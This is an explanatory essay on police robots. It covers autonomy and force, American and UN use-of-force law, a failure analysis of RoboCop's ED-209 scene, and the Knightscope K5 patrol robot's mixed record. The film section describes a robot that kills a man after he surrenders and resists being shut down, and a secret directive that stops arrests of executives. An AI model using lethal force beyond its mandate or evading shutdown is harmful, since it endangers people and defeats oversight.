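# Police robots and automated enforcement: the ED-209 problem

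## Police robots, degrees of autonomy and the rules on force

Police forces use robots for work that would endanger officers or take up hours of their time. The robots lift suspected bombs, look into rooms where a gunman may be hiding, watch car parks and fly to emergency calls ahead of officers. Most carry no weapon. According to Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, and the robots spread more widely in the early 2000s.

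In the film *RoboCop* (1987), the police robot ED-209 kills a man who has already dropped his gun. The ED-209 problem is the danger of giving a machine the power to use serious force when it cannot reliably judge the situation. The name is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. How far a real machine raises the problem depends on how much it decides for itself and how much harm it can do, and the two can vary independently.

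### Autonomy and force

A remote-controlled robot has the least autonomy, since a human operator decides its movements and use of force from a distance. An autonomous robot has the most, since it selects and carries out actions without a human deciding each one. Ordinary human-in-the-loop systems fall between the two, because a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. The same robot can have different degrees of autonomy for different actions. A drone may fly itself to an address, for example, while its pilot controls everything else, so calling a robot "autonomous" means little without specifying which actions the word covers.

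The force a police robot could use ranges from that of a camera on wheels, which can hurt people only by running into them, to firearms and explosives. Between these extremes are less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers and pepper spray, which police use to stop a person without killing them. These weapons can still injure or kill, so the common term "non-lethal" overstates their safety.

| Machine | Who decides how it moves | Force it can apply | Who decides on force |
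|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-disposal robot, such as the PackBot | Operator | Mechanical arm; tear gas on some robots | Operator |
| Spot robot dog | Operator, though it can also run set routes alone | Its 75-pound body and an optional arm | Operator |
| Patrol robot, such as the K5 | The robot's software | No weapon, but a 420-pound body | Nobody; it sends alerts to people |
| Armed drone | Pilot or programmed route | Usually pepper spray, tear gas or a Taser | Usually the pilot |
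| Automated gun | Fixed mount; software can aim | Lethal | A person who approves each shot, or software alone |

A machine's place in the table can change with the job. Becher (2025), in *Brace Yourself, Robot Cops May Be Coming to a Police Force*, describes a 2024 hotel standoff in Texas in which an armed man fired repeatedly at officers. The police sent in a bomb-squad robot, which also came under fire, and used it to release tear gas and pin the man down. They had used a tool for handling explosives as a means of force without making it any more autonomous. Becher also describes the RT-G, a 270-pound spherical patrol robot from China that steers itself and carries net launchers, tear gas and stun grenades. Its weapons and self-steering bring it nearer to ED-209 than the unarmed K5 is, though how near depends on whether a person fires the weapons.

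Armed drones also date back at least to 2014, when a design firm demonstrated a Taser drone on one of its own interns. Peter Asaro, a scholar of technology at The New School in New York, lists this example in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016), along with a police department in Lucknow, India, that had acquired five drones to pepper-spray crowds. He observes that engineers can already build a system that aims and fires a gun with some accuracy. It is far harder to build one that fires only when the law would consider it necessary, at the right person and in proportion to the threat.

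### How widely police use robots

The best recent figures on police robots are for Spot, a four-legged machine made by the American company Boston Dynamics. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (units for armed standoffs and similar operations) in the US and Canada were using it in November 2025, according to company data that Kelly reported. About 2,000 Spots were in use worldwide, most of them by industrial customers such as manufacturers and utilities, but the company said police interest had surged over the previous two years. The basic machine costs about $100,000. The Massachusetts State Police paid about $250,000 for each of its two, including add-ons.

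Purchases continued in 2026. TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026) reported that the squad bought the Spot to work beside five robots on treads and already planned to buy a second. An operator nearly a mile away can use it to open a door, pick up a suspected bomb and place it in a safe container. TechSpot's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs could soon be working with ICE* (2026) described an August notice of a possible federal purchase worth $1 million to $2 million. *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reported that by late September ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had a contract to use Spot in hazardous places such as border tunnels.

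Drones are spreading faster. In a "drone as first responder" programme, a police drone flies from a rooftop to an emergency call and often arrives before the officers. US departments need a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly beyond the pilot's sight, and in April 2025 the agency made waivers much quicker to get. FAA records obtained by the EFF, a digital-rights group, show that over 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies received waivers between then and February 2026, compared with 976 waivers in the seven years before. Many holders have not started flying. CJTTEC, a US centre that evaluates technology for criminal justice, estimated that 1,700 agencies used drones in some capacity but that only several dozen had a first-responder programme, though it said the exact number was unknown.

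These drones carry cameras, not weapons, but they have become somewhat more autonomous. In the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, a retired officer who runs the programme in Campbell, California, says a box opens and the drone flies a pre-programmed route to the call. The EFF notes that one operator can now oversee several drones at once. Axon, which makes the Taser, is one of the companies selling these systems.

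The Seattle police say that their Spot cannot carry weapons and does not use AI to make independent decisions, but that applies only to their department's robot. Boston Dynamics asks police customers to explain how they will use a Spot before it ships one, but Beryl Lipton, a researcher at the EFF, told Kelly that the public cannot rely on a company's goodwill. Lipton pointed out that guns come with rules on their use, whoever makes them. The rules that already govern police officers' use of guns are the natural test for a machine.

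### The American rules on force

In the US the main limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures, and shooting a suspect counts as a seizure. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court settled when police may shoot someone to stop them escaping. One night in 1974 a Memphis officer, Elton Hymon, answered a burglary call and saw Edward Garner stop at a backyard fence. Hymon could see Garner's face and hands by flashlight and was "reasonably sure" that he was unarmed. When Garner began to climb, Hymon shot him in the back of the head, which a Tennessee statute allowed.

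The Court held the statute unconstitutional as applied to unarmed suspects who pose no danger. Police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only if it is necessary to prevent escape and they have probable cause (solid factual grounds) to believe the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to someone. They must also give a warning where feasible.

Hymon read the scene correctly in that case but followed a bad rule. A robot with perfect sensors could do the same, which is why Asaro calls the prospect of a machine that perfectly followed most American use-of-force policies "downright scary".

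In the same opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that handguns had given the old common-law rule, which let officers kill any fleeing felon, a different and harsher meaning. The rule dated from a time when deadly force mostly meant a hand-to-hand struggle in which the officer was in danger too. Handguns let police kill from a distance. A remotely controlled robot increases that distance and can take the officer out of danger altogether.

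*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the test of reasonableness to all force that police use in a stop or arrest. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, had hurried out of a shop because the queue for orange juice was too long, and an officer found this suspicious. Police handcuffed him during an insulin reaction, thinking he was drunk, and left him with a broken foot. The Court ruled that judges must ask how a reasonable officer on the scene would have acted, without hindsight. *Part II*, a lesson from the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, lists the main factors: how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, and whether the suspect was resisting or fleeing. The list is not complete, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also has jurors consider how much time the officer had, how circumstances changed during that time, and what effort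 the officer made to limit the force.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts judging an officer's use of force must consider the "totality of the circumstances", an inquiry with "no time limit". Earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look threatening, or show it to be innocent. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and, two seconds later, fired into the car without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. The lower courts had found the shooting lawful after considering only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car. The Supreme Court sent the case back.

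This is awkward for any machine that reacts only to what its camera shows at one instant. A hand moving towards a pocket means something different after a threat than after an officer has asked for a driving licence. To apply the American test, a system would need a record of the encounter and a way to work out how its parts relate.

The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether it counts against officers if they created the danger themselves, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car. The same question could arise if police drove a robot into a room and the person inside panicked. Robots also weaken the usual justification for force. Much of the law makes allowance for officers who fear for their lives and have no time to think. An operator in another building has no such fear, and shooting the robot only damages equipment, so the operator can usually wait unless someone else is in danger.

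### The international rules

The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) are stricter on several points. They are not a treaty, but many of the key norms in them and in an earlier UN code are widely regarded as binding international law, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

The first requirement is necessity. Police must try non-violent means as far as possible, and may use force only if other means fail or hold no promise of working. The second is proportionality, which means the force must fit the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim. Police may use firearms against people only when there is a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

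Before using firearms, officers must also identify themselves and give a clear warning, "with sufficient time for the warning to be observed". They may skip this if it would put them or others at undue risk, or would plainly be pointless. The first exception covers fewer cases when the officer is a mile away. A loudspeaker countdown alone does not meet the duty, because the delay is meant to let the person comply, and someone has to notice whether they have.

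The United Nations text encourages police to develop less-lethal weapons to reduce deaths, but calls for careful evaluation of the risk to bystanders and careful control of how the weapons are used.

### What lawful force requires someone to judge

Taken together, the American and international rules require the user of force to answer at least five questions, often within seconds:

1. Is there a threat? Spotting a gun is only part of this. A security guard may carry one lawfully, and an unarmed person may be about to push someone off a roof.
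2. Is the threat imminent? A man who shouts that he will kill his neighbour tomorrow is dangerous, but this does not license anyone to shoot him now.
3. Has the person heard and understood the order, and had time to obey it? The person may be deaf, a small child, a speaker of another language or, like Graham, seriously ill.
4. Has the person surrendered? The answer can change between the decision to fire and the shot, so the user of force has to keep asking.
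5. Would less force do, or none? That requires a view of the alternatives, including talking, backing away and waiting for help.

Better cameras help most with the first question, but only with part of it. The others depend largely on what a person means, knows or is about to do. Asaro argues that existing standards rely heavily on human judgements of someone's capacity and intention to do harm, which engineers would find difficult to reproduce in a technical system. Human officers also get these judgements wrong, as Graham's case shows. The operator of a remote-controlled robot still answers all five questions, but through a video feed that may miss a whispered reply or a hand outside the frame. If a robot uses force autonomously, its software has to answer them.

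Under the UN principles, governments must also train officers and test them against proficiency standards before arming them. The nearest equivalent for a machine is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

The principles also assume that someone will answer for a wrongful shooting. Officers must report deaths and injuries, and superiors are responsible if they knew or should have known of unlawful force and did not do all they could to stop it. Obeying an order is no defence for an officer who knew the order was manifestly unlawful and could have refused it. Software has no such knowledge and cannot stand trial. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

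## The ED-209 scene in RoboCop as a chain of failures

*RoboCop* takes place in a near-future Detroit where a corporation, Omni Consumer Products (OCP), runs the police under contract. OCP wants to replace the old city with a new development, Delta City, but first has to get rid of the crime. Its senior president, Dick Jones, proposes to do this with the Enforcement Droid Series 209, or ED-209, a seven-foot walking robot with guns for arms. He presents it to the board both as a police officer who never eats or sleeps and as "the hot military product for the next decade".

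### What happens in the boardroom

Jones picks a junior executive, Kinney, to play the suspect in a mock arrest. Kinney takes a Desert Eagle pistol and, as instructed, points it threateningly at the robot. The robot responds, "Please put down your weapon. You have 20 seconds to comply" (Dirks, *RoboCop (1987)*). Kinney throws the gun away. ED-209 steps forward, growls and tells him he now has 15 seconds.

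The scientists try frantically to shut the robot off, according to the synopsis in GONET.TV's *RoboCop*. Kinney tries to hide among the other executives, who push him back into the line of fire. When the count reaches zero, ED-209 announces that it may now use physical force and shoots Kinney. It keeps firing for about 15 seconds and stops only when the engineers unplug it.

The chairman, known only as the Old Man, tells Jones that he is "very disappointed". Jones answers, "I'm sure it's only a glitch, a temporary setback." The Old Man is aghast at the word "glitch", but mainly because the setback could cost $50 million in interest payments. A younger executive, Bob Morton, uses the opening to pitch his own project, RoboCop, a robot body with a human brain.

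### Six points at which Kinney could have lived

An accident investigator would look for every point at which something could have prevented the death, and the boardroom offers at least six.

ED-209 does not register that Kinney no longer has the gun. The film never explains why, and the two obvious explanations call for different repairs. In the film magazine MovieMaker's reading, the robot does not see Kinney drop the gun, which would be a fault in the sensors or in the software that interprets them. A fan theory in TV Tropes' *Fridge / RoboCop (1987)* is that the robot had told Kinney to put the gun down and did not count throwing it as doing so, in which case a better camera would not have helped. The robot's logs might show which explanation is right, but nobody in the film asks for them.

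Whatever caused the first error, ED-209 has another 15 seconds to correct it. During that time Kinney is empty-handed and trying to get away, and a room full of people is panicking on his behalf, all of which is evidence that he is not an armed attacker. The countdown continues anyway, as if ED-209 had stopped checking whether he was a threat once it started counting.

ED-209 also treats the end of the countdown as permission to fire. A warning gives a person time to obey, but missing the deadline does not show that they are dangerous. Even if Kinney had kept the gun, the robot would have needed reason to think he was about to hurt somebody, and he was pointing it mostly at a machine.

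ED-209 has no safe state, the engineering term for a condition a machine falls back to when something goes wrong. A train, for example, stops when its brakes lose pressure. A police robot could hold its fire, lock its weapons or hand the decision to a person when its assessment of a situation is uncertain. Stopping can also do harm, as when a robot freezes while a gunman is shooting hostages, but in the boardroom it would have harmed no one.

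The technicians cannot stop the robot until they cut its power, and by then Kinney is dead. An emergency stop has to act faster than the machine can do harm and work even when the software fails.

Lastly, the demonstration used live ammunition on a person. TV Tropes asks why anyone would load the robot for a boardroom demonstration, or give Kinney a loaded pistol for it. If the guns had been empty, the demonstration would have been embarrassing but useful as a test, even with all the other failures.

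Some of the six failures were much harder to prevent than others. Getting a machine to recognise a surrender and revise its judgement is a hard research problem, but fitting an off switch and leaving the gun unloaded are not. With those simple precautions, Kinney would have survived even if OCP had left the hard problem unsolved.

### The company behind the machine

Jones's word "glitch" implies a sound design with one small fault, which is hard to believe when so many safeguards were missing. A later scene shows how little the design mattered to him. Furious that Morton has upstaged him, Jones confronts Morton in the men's room. Phoenix New Times' *The 1987 RoboCop's ED-209* quotes Jones as saying that he had "a guaranteed military sale" and asking who cares whether the robot worked. The fan site's version of the plan adds renovation programmes and 25 years of spare parts. Under that plan,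 an unreliable robot might even be more profitable, since it would need more repairs.

OCP builds the robot, tests it and runs the police force that would use it, so no independent buyer can refuse delivery. Morton's alternative is hardly more humane. He has already had the most suitable officers assigned to the most dangerous areas, and Booker (2019) explains in *Robocop (Director Paul Verhoeven, 1987)* that OCP hopes one of them will die and supply the brain.

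Kinney's death does not end the ED-209 programme either. Jones later sends an ED-209 after RoboCop, and it tumbles down a flight of stairs because its feet are too big and clumsy for the steps. The fall is more telling because Booker calls this machine "revamped". Even a successful demonstration on the boardroom's flat floor would have shown little about how the robot would cope with a city full of staircases. Near the end of the film, another ED-209 guards the entrance to OCP's headquarters while Jones takes advantage of a police strike to urge the board to put the robots all over the city.

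The film alludes to the Vietnam War. Jones says he has programmed the robot for "urban pacification", a phrase from the war, and the scientist who operates it is called Dr. McNamara, after the wartime secretary of defense. Booker reads ED-209 as a symbol of the technological arrogance that took the United States into Vietnam, where it expected superior firepower to bring victory.

### RoboCop's judgement and the hidden directive

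The film's alternative to ED-209 is RoboCop, a machine with a person inside. Morton's team builds him from the body of a murdered officer, Alex Murphy, and gives him three directives: serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. Booker thinks the film's fairly clear message is that technology works best when it keeps a human face and people control it. In a scene that contrasts with the one in the boardroom, RoboCop shoots a man who is holding a woman hostage, then stops shooting when the remaining attacker gives up.

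His record elsewhere is worse. He pulls an armed hostage-taker away from the mayor and then punches him through a window to his death. He also beats a crime boss, Clarence Boddicker, until Boddicker confesses to working for Jones. RoboCop's human side wants to kill Boddicker unlawfully, in revenge for Murphy's murder, but his third directive, a programmed rule, stops him. The film therefore gives less support than it first seems to for the idea that a human brain is enough.

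RoboCop also has a classified fourth directive. When he tries to arrest Jones, his systems begin to shut down, and Jones explains, "Any attempt to arrest a senior officer of OCP results in shutdown." Jones had added the rule without Morton's knowledge. So OCP's engineers could make an armed machine stop reliably, but they used that ability to protect senior executives from arrest. Kinney, a junior executive, had to depend on someone unplugging ED-209.

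The directive protects Jones because of his job, regardless of what he does. He can confess to ordering Morton's murder and remain safe from arrest. At the end he takes the Old Man hostage at gunpoint, and RoboCop still cannot act until the Old Man fires Jones. A police robot could perceive everything correctly and still enforce the law unequally, and if the rule responsible were secret, the public could not know why.

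### Wallach and Allen on moral machines

Wallach and Allen (2009) also use the scene in *Moral Machines*, a philosophical book about how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. According to Yale Scientific, Wallach places any technology on two dimensions: autonomy, which is what it has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity, which is what information it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither. A thermostat has a little of both because it can sense the temperature and turn on a furnace. ED-209 can kill but cannot use the most important fact in the room, that Kinney has no gun.

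A summary of the book describes the software of existing autonomous systems as "ethically blind" because no explicit moral reasoning goes into its decisions. That is true of ED-209, but the robot could have spared Kinney without a theory of ethics by checking for a weapon before firing. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, a 2007 journal article, allows for this modest kind of improvement, treating sensitivity to moral considerations in limited contexts as an extension of engineers' ordinary concern with safety controls. Better decisions by the robot would not have changed people's decisions to load it with live ammunition and leave out an off switch.

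### Sparrow on recognising surrender

The most detailed argument comes from the ethics of war. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, which takes its title from the film, Sparrow (2015) asks whether armies may use autonomous weapons that cannot reliably tell when an enemy has surrendered. The laws of war forbid attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

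Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine could not recognise surrender, but he gives several reasons why it is hard, the first of which is perception. Software might find enemy soldiers by looking for a body-sized heat source within half a metre of something that reflects radar like a gun. To notice a surrender, it must also follow their actions, such as dropping their weapons, leaving cover and raising their hands.

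Signs of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit, so the machine has to work out what people intend by them. On Sparrow's analysis, someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy, intends the enemy to see this, and intends to make it so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. If the first intention is genuine, giving the signal immediately changes their moral status, much as saying "I promise" creates a promise.

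Some people also fake surrender, so a weapon that accepted every white flag would be easy to fool. Soldiers could surrender whenever it came near and resume fighting when it left. To prevent this, the weapon would have to tell a sincere surrender from a false one, which is harder than recognising the signal.

Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how reliable such a machine would have to be. It might have to match what human soldiers actually achieve, a standard he associates with the roboticist Ronald Arkin. It might have to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort, which many do not. Or it might have to be nearly perfect, since people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked at all and human limits need not apply to machines. Sparrow does not choose between them, but in 2015 he expected that even the lowest might take some time to reach.

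He then considers four ways round the problem:

- A human could approve every attack. This gives up much of the military advantage, because the weapon could no longer act when communications fail or when events move too fast for people.
- The weapon could attack only other robots, units that are firing, or enemy weapons, or it could carry only "non-lethal" arms. The first two restrictions make it much less useful. The others still endanger people: rubber bullets can hit an eye, and gas can suffocate someone with asthma.
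- Troops could carry electronic surrender beacons. Irregular fighters would not have them, and a soldier who lost one could not surrender to the machine.
- Armies could use the weapon only where surrender is easy to recognise. A tank crew, for example, turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. Sparrow thinks this is the most promising option, though it rules out much of warfare.

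Sparrow stops short of calling for a ban. He compares some autonomous weapons to a torpedo. If a ship surrenders after the launch, its sinking is a tragedy, but the person who fired did nothing wrong. He says weapons that strike soon after launch, at targets a person has just checked, are on a "tight leash". He finds it much harder to defend a robot submarine that hunts warships across a wide area. It is on a "long leash", and nobody has checked whether a particular target has surrendered.

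The torpedo comparison does not excuse ED-209's failure to detect a surrender. Twenty seconds may be a short time in a naval battle, but the robot announces them as the time allowed for surrender, so it should be able to tell within them whether the person has complied.

#### Does the argument apply to police?

In war, enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets until they surrender, whereas police need grounds for every shot. ED-209 in effect applies the military rule to Kinney, a man in an office. A robot built to the police standard would only have to detect that he no longer had a gun, without having to understand surrender.

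This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Someone who obeys an order to put down a gun must first move it, and for a second or two that can look like taking aim. The robot then has to judge intention. Sparrow ranks infantry and irregular fighters in cities among the hardest cases. Police work has similar difficulties, with doorways, crowds, poor light and people with no agreed signal for surrender.

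Some of his objections are weaker here. Police can usually keep in contact with a robot, and many standoffs leave time for a person to decide, so requiring human approval hinders them less than it would an army. They can also tolerate being fooled by false surrenders more often, as long as only the robot is at risk.

#### Replies to Sparrow

One reply is that people miss surrenders too. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, compares the ability of autonomous weapons and human soldiers to comply with the law of war. This is a fairer test than perfection if the aim is to save lives, but it needs error rates for both in the same situations. It should also account for the fact that a software fault, unlike one officer's carelessness, may be in every robot of the same model.

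*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers critics who say that autonomous weapons cannot recognize subtle cues of surrender. It concedes "very real limitations" but describes modern systems as a step towards less brutal warfare. Even if that is right, it compares these systems with other weapons of war, while the alternative to a police robot may be an officer who talks or waits.

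Part of Sparrow's case is also weaker now. He wrote that even the best computer vision could not let moving machines recognise objects reliably in real time, but computer vision has improved enormously since 2015. At least one real sentry gun is reputed to recognise raised arms as surrender. His point about intention holds up better, though whether smarter machines would avoid ED-209's error is now a practical question.

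### What the film leaves out

The audience knows from the start that Kinney is harmless. Police encounters are seldom that clear, and police or their machines can also make the opposite mistake of holding back while someone is killed. The boardroom scene shows only the wrongful shooting, so it can't help anyone decide how to weigh the two errors.

The scene also makes the fault easy to see. ED-209 growls and stumbles, and after falling down the stairs it seems to throw a tantrum. Real software can make a fatal mistake with no outward sign of trouble. Because the robot acts alone, the scene leaves out a common arrangement in real policing, in which a machine supplies information and a person decides. No one investigates the death, so the film can leave open who was legally responsible.

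Phoenix New Times reports that the ED-209s in the 2014 remake patrol the streets of a US-occupied Tehran and seem to function exactly as intended, but their reliability does not settle whether they should be there.

### Questions for real machines

The failures in the film suggest questions to ask about any real system that can hurt people or send armed officers after them:

1. Can it detect the facts that should make it stop, in the places where police will use it?
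2. Does it keep checking, and can new evidence cancel an earlier judgement?
3. Does it act on evidence of danger, or on something weaker, such as an expired deadline or a computer match?
4. What does it do when it is unsure, or when it loses contact with its operator?
5. Who can stop it, and can they do so before it causes harm?
6. How did its makers test it, and what risks did the test impose on people?
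7. Who gains from calling a failure a glitch, and can anyone outside the company examine the records?
8. Do its rules exempt anyone, and can the public read them?

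## Unarmed patrol robots and their record

The Knightscope K5 is the best-known real patrol robot. Its maker, a Californian company founded in 2013, leases it to police departments, casinos, hospitals and shopping centres. It carries no weapon, so it cannot repeat ED-209's mistake. But a police robot must also navigate, notice trouble and alert someone, and the K5 has a public record on these simpler tasks going back to 2016.

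### How the K5 works

The fifth-generation K5 is about 5 feet 4 inches tall and 3 feet wide, weighs 420 pounds and moves at up to 3 miles an hour, according to Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot*. It has four cameras that together provide a 360-degree view, a thermal camera, four microphones, a loudspeaker and strobe lights.

It navigates by simultaneous localisation and mapping. Six lidar units measure the distance to nearby surfaces with laser pulses, and 13 sonar sensors do the same with sound. Encoders measure how far each wheel has turned, and inertial sensors detect changes in speed and direction. The software combines these readings into a map of the site and an estimate of the robot's position on it, and corrects both as the robot moves. Satellite positioning matters less because the signal is poor indoors and between tall buildings.

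Donaldson equates this with "Level 5" autonomy, the top of the scale for driverless cars. The comparison is generous, because a Level 5 car could go anywhere a human driver could, while the K5 keeps to smooth ground and ramps on a site that Knightscope's engineers have already surveyed and set up.

The K5 can also identify vehicles and phones. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reported that Knightscope had advertised a reader that scans 1,200 number plates a minute. NBC Washington's *Security Robots Expand Across US, With Few Tangible Results* adds that the robot can record MAC addresses, the identifiers that phones broadcast. A MAC address doesn't include a name, but if the robot records the same one near three break-ins, police can look for that phone.

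People still do most of the judging. When a police department is the client, dispatchers or officers can watch the video live. Private clients can have Knightscope's analysts watch around the clock. Clients can also use a web page to change a patrol, park the robot or sound an alarm. The K5 moves on its own, but its usefulness in an emergency depends on a person at the other end of a mobile phone connection. Donaldson writes that Knightscope's engineers at first assumed the phone networks would always be available, then met unexpected outages even in big cities.

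William Santana Li, the chief executive, calls arming the robots a "bright red line" that he will not cross.

### The toddler and the fountain

In 2016 a Knightscope K5 security robot at the Stanford Shopping Center in Silicon Valley hit a 16-month-old boy, bruised his leg and ran over his foot. Knightscope apologised for what it called a "freakish accident". 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* repeats the company's account that the robot veered to avoid the child, who then ran backwards into it. According to a 2021 NBC News report, which UltraTaco reposted on a forum in *autonomous security robots roaming the streets*, the company invited the family to visit its headquarters, and they declined.

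If the company's account is right, the robot detected the boy and hurt him anyway. To swerve around a person, a robot has to predict where they will go next, and toddlers are hard to predict. They are also common in shopping centres, so "freakish" is an odd word for the cause of the accident and explains as little as "glitch" did in the OCP boardroom.

The next year another K5 slipped on the steps beside a fountain at Washington Harbour, a development in Washington, D.C., and fell into the water. Knightscope tweeted a joke in the robot's voice about humans being allowed to take a dip in hot weather. Li told the *New York Times* that the company was investigating and would deliver a new robot for free. A wheeled robot has to detect where the floor stops, which can be harder than detecting a wall, and a single failure to do so ended this robot's patrol.

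### The button in Huntington Park

Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, put a K5 in one of its parks in June 2019. The police named it HP RoboCop, and it had "POLICE" written on its body. When a fight broke out in the car park, a visitor called Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button. The loudspeaker replied, "step out of the way". She kept pressing, then crouched in front of the camera in case it needed a view of her face.

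Her companion, Rudy Espericuta, called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance took away a woman who was bleeding from the head. Meanwhile, the robot had continued along its route, stopping now and then to ask visitors to keep the park clean.

The button was working as configured. Cosme Lozano, the police chief, told NBC News that it called Knightscope because the department had not yet connected it to its own dispatchers. The live video also went only to Knightscope. "That's why we're not advertising those features," he said, and the park had no sign explaining what the robot did. But people could still see a large button on a machine marked "POLICE" and expect it to call the police.

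Knightscope had its own reason to leave people unsure what the robot could do. Stacy Stephens, a co-founder, said a would-be criminal might imagine all sorts of abilities and decide to go somewhere else. Unfortunately, the same uncertainty can also mislead the public. A snack-bar worker said people felt secure enough with the robot there to leave their children, and one mother asked the reporter whether she should still call 911.

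### New York and San Antonio

New York City gave a K5 the overnight shift in the Times Square subway station. According to the San Antonio Report, the city cut the pilot short after it had to assign officers to chaperone the robot. 404 Media instead reported that the pilot expired in 2024, by which time the robot was reportedly sitting unused in an empty shopfront. City leaders did not answer questions about why they had not renewed it.

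San Antonio's airport gave the K5 a narrower job, away from the public. Staff sometimes set off alarms by opening secure doors by mistake, and federal rules require someone to respond to each alarm. The robot would go to the door so that an official in the command centre could check the person's badge through its camera. The city council approved the contract 7 to 3 after about 45 minutes of debate. It cost $21,000 a year, and the airport could cancel after as little as 30 days.

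The month-long test in 2024 went badly. An airport spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and navigating, and did not respond efficiently to a door alarm. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *San Antonio airport scraps security robot after glitchy trial* adds that the robot's video and audio were unreliable. The airport returned the robot and refused to pay the fee, saying the project had never got beyond a free trial. Knightscope had announced it in a press release as a new deployment. The company declined to comment on the outcome, though Li defended the technology.

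Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, told 404 Media that AI cannot handle the ambiguous situations guards face every day. The airport's task had little ambiguity, so this is the most damaging of the K5's failures. The city lost very little because the council had been cautious, with a free trial and an easy exit.

### Ten months in Dublin, Ohio

Dublin, a suburb of Columbus, put its K5, "DubBot", in a parking garage on 25 July 2025 and ended the programme on 12 May 2026. In that time the robot identified no criminal incidents, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. A city spokeswoman said it "did not fully meet our operational needs".

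Two robots cost Dublin $128,080 for one year, according to city figures reported by Vugrincic (2026) in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*. The second robot, meant for a park, never went into service. Dublin expects $60,532 back from Knightscope, which would leave a net cost of $67,548, slightly more than a full year's fee for one robot. The city originally planned to spend $238,440 on two robots over two years, according to Landymore in *Ohio Police Fire Robocop for Helping Make Zero Arrests*.

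A record of zero crimes detected is hard to interpret. The garage may have had no crime, or the robot may have missed it. The robot's defenders can also argue that it deterred criminals.

### Do patrol robots reduce crime?

Knightscope's main claim is that the K5 deters crime. Li compares the robot to a marked police car parked in a high-risk area, which changes how people behave when they see it, whether or not it catches anyone. This is plausible, and if it is true, counting arrests is the wrong way to judge the robot.

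The strongest figures in favour of patrol robots come from the city of Huntington Park. Police there compared June to December 2018, before the robot arrived, with the same months in 2019. Crime and incident reports from the park it patrolled fell from 48 to 26, and arrests rose from 11 to 14. The police chief and the city manager told councillors that the robot was having a positive effect.

The fall in reports is probably not just luck. If incidents occurred independently and at a constant rate, a gap that wide would appear only once or twice in a hundred such comparisons. The rise in arrests could easily be chance. But the calculation doesn't show that the robot caused the fall, and other things changed too. The city was building an aquatics centre in the park in 2019, and the works blocked part of the robot's path. They may also have kept visitors away, which could have reduced the number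 of incidents. Reports made by pressing the robot's button instead of dialling 911 would not have appeared in the police figures. And if criminals went elsewhere, as Stephens hoped, the crimes they committed there would look like crimes prevented in a count taken only inside the park.

The usual way to estimate a robot's effect is to compare its site with similar places that had no robot. Reports at the park fell by 22. If reports at a comparable park had fallen by 15 over the same months, the robot would account for about 7 of the 22. A city with ten similar car parks could get a more reliable estimate by putting robots in five chosen at random and also counting crime in the surrounding streets. NBC Washington found that Knightscope had published little evidence of any kind that its robots reduce crime, even though its website said that they "predict and prevent" it.

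In Las Vegas, the company told local news outlets that a K5 had brought a "significant drop in 911 calls" at a large apartment complex. The owner had introduced the robot as part of a broader programme against crime, and a police spokesman said of the improvement, "I cannot say it was due to the robot." The owner's spokeswoman had seen no dramatic change since the robot arrived, though she thought it was a great tool.

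Salem, Oregon, shows how misleading a simple before-and-after comparison can be. Early in 2026 the city tried three patrol robots from another company, Daxbot, in a downtown parking garage. They recorded number plates, photographed vehicles that broke the rules and shared the data with police. A police sergeant told 404 Media that complaints about the garage are "drastically down", but he was comparing the present with the time before the pilot ended, which taken at face value would suggest that removing the robots prevented crime. He could not say whether the cause was new traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols.

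The robots' recordings are a more modest benefit, but easier to check. A casino in California told NBC that footage from one of its Knightscope robots had prevented a lawsuit by a woman who fell and blamed the casino. The city of Hayward, also in California, had clear pictures of a man knocking over its K5 but arrested no one. Knightscope stressed the brutality of that attack, but MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* found that the police report described the robot as working properly, with no apparent damage. When NBC asked Lozano in 2021 which arrests Huntington Park's robot had led to, he could point mainly to those of people who had tipped over or vandalised the robot.

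### The count of cancelled programmes

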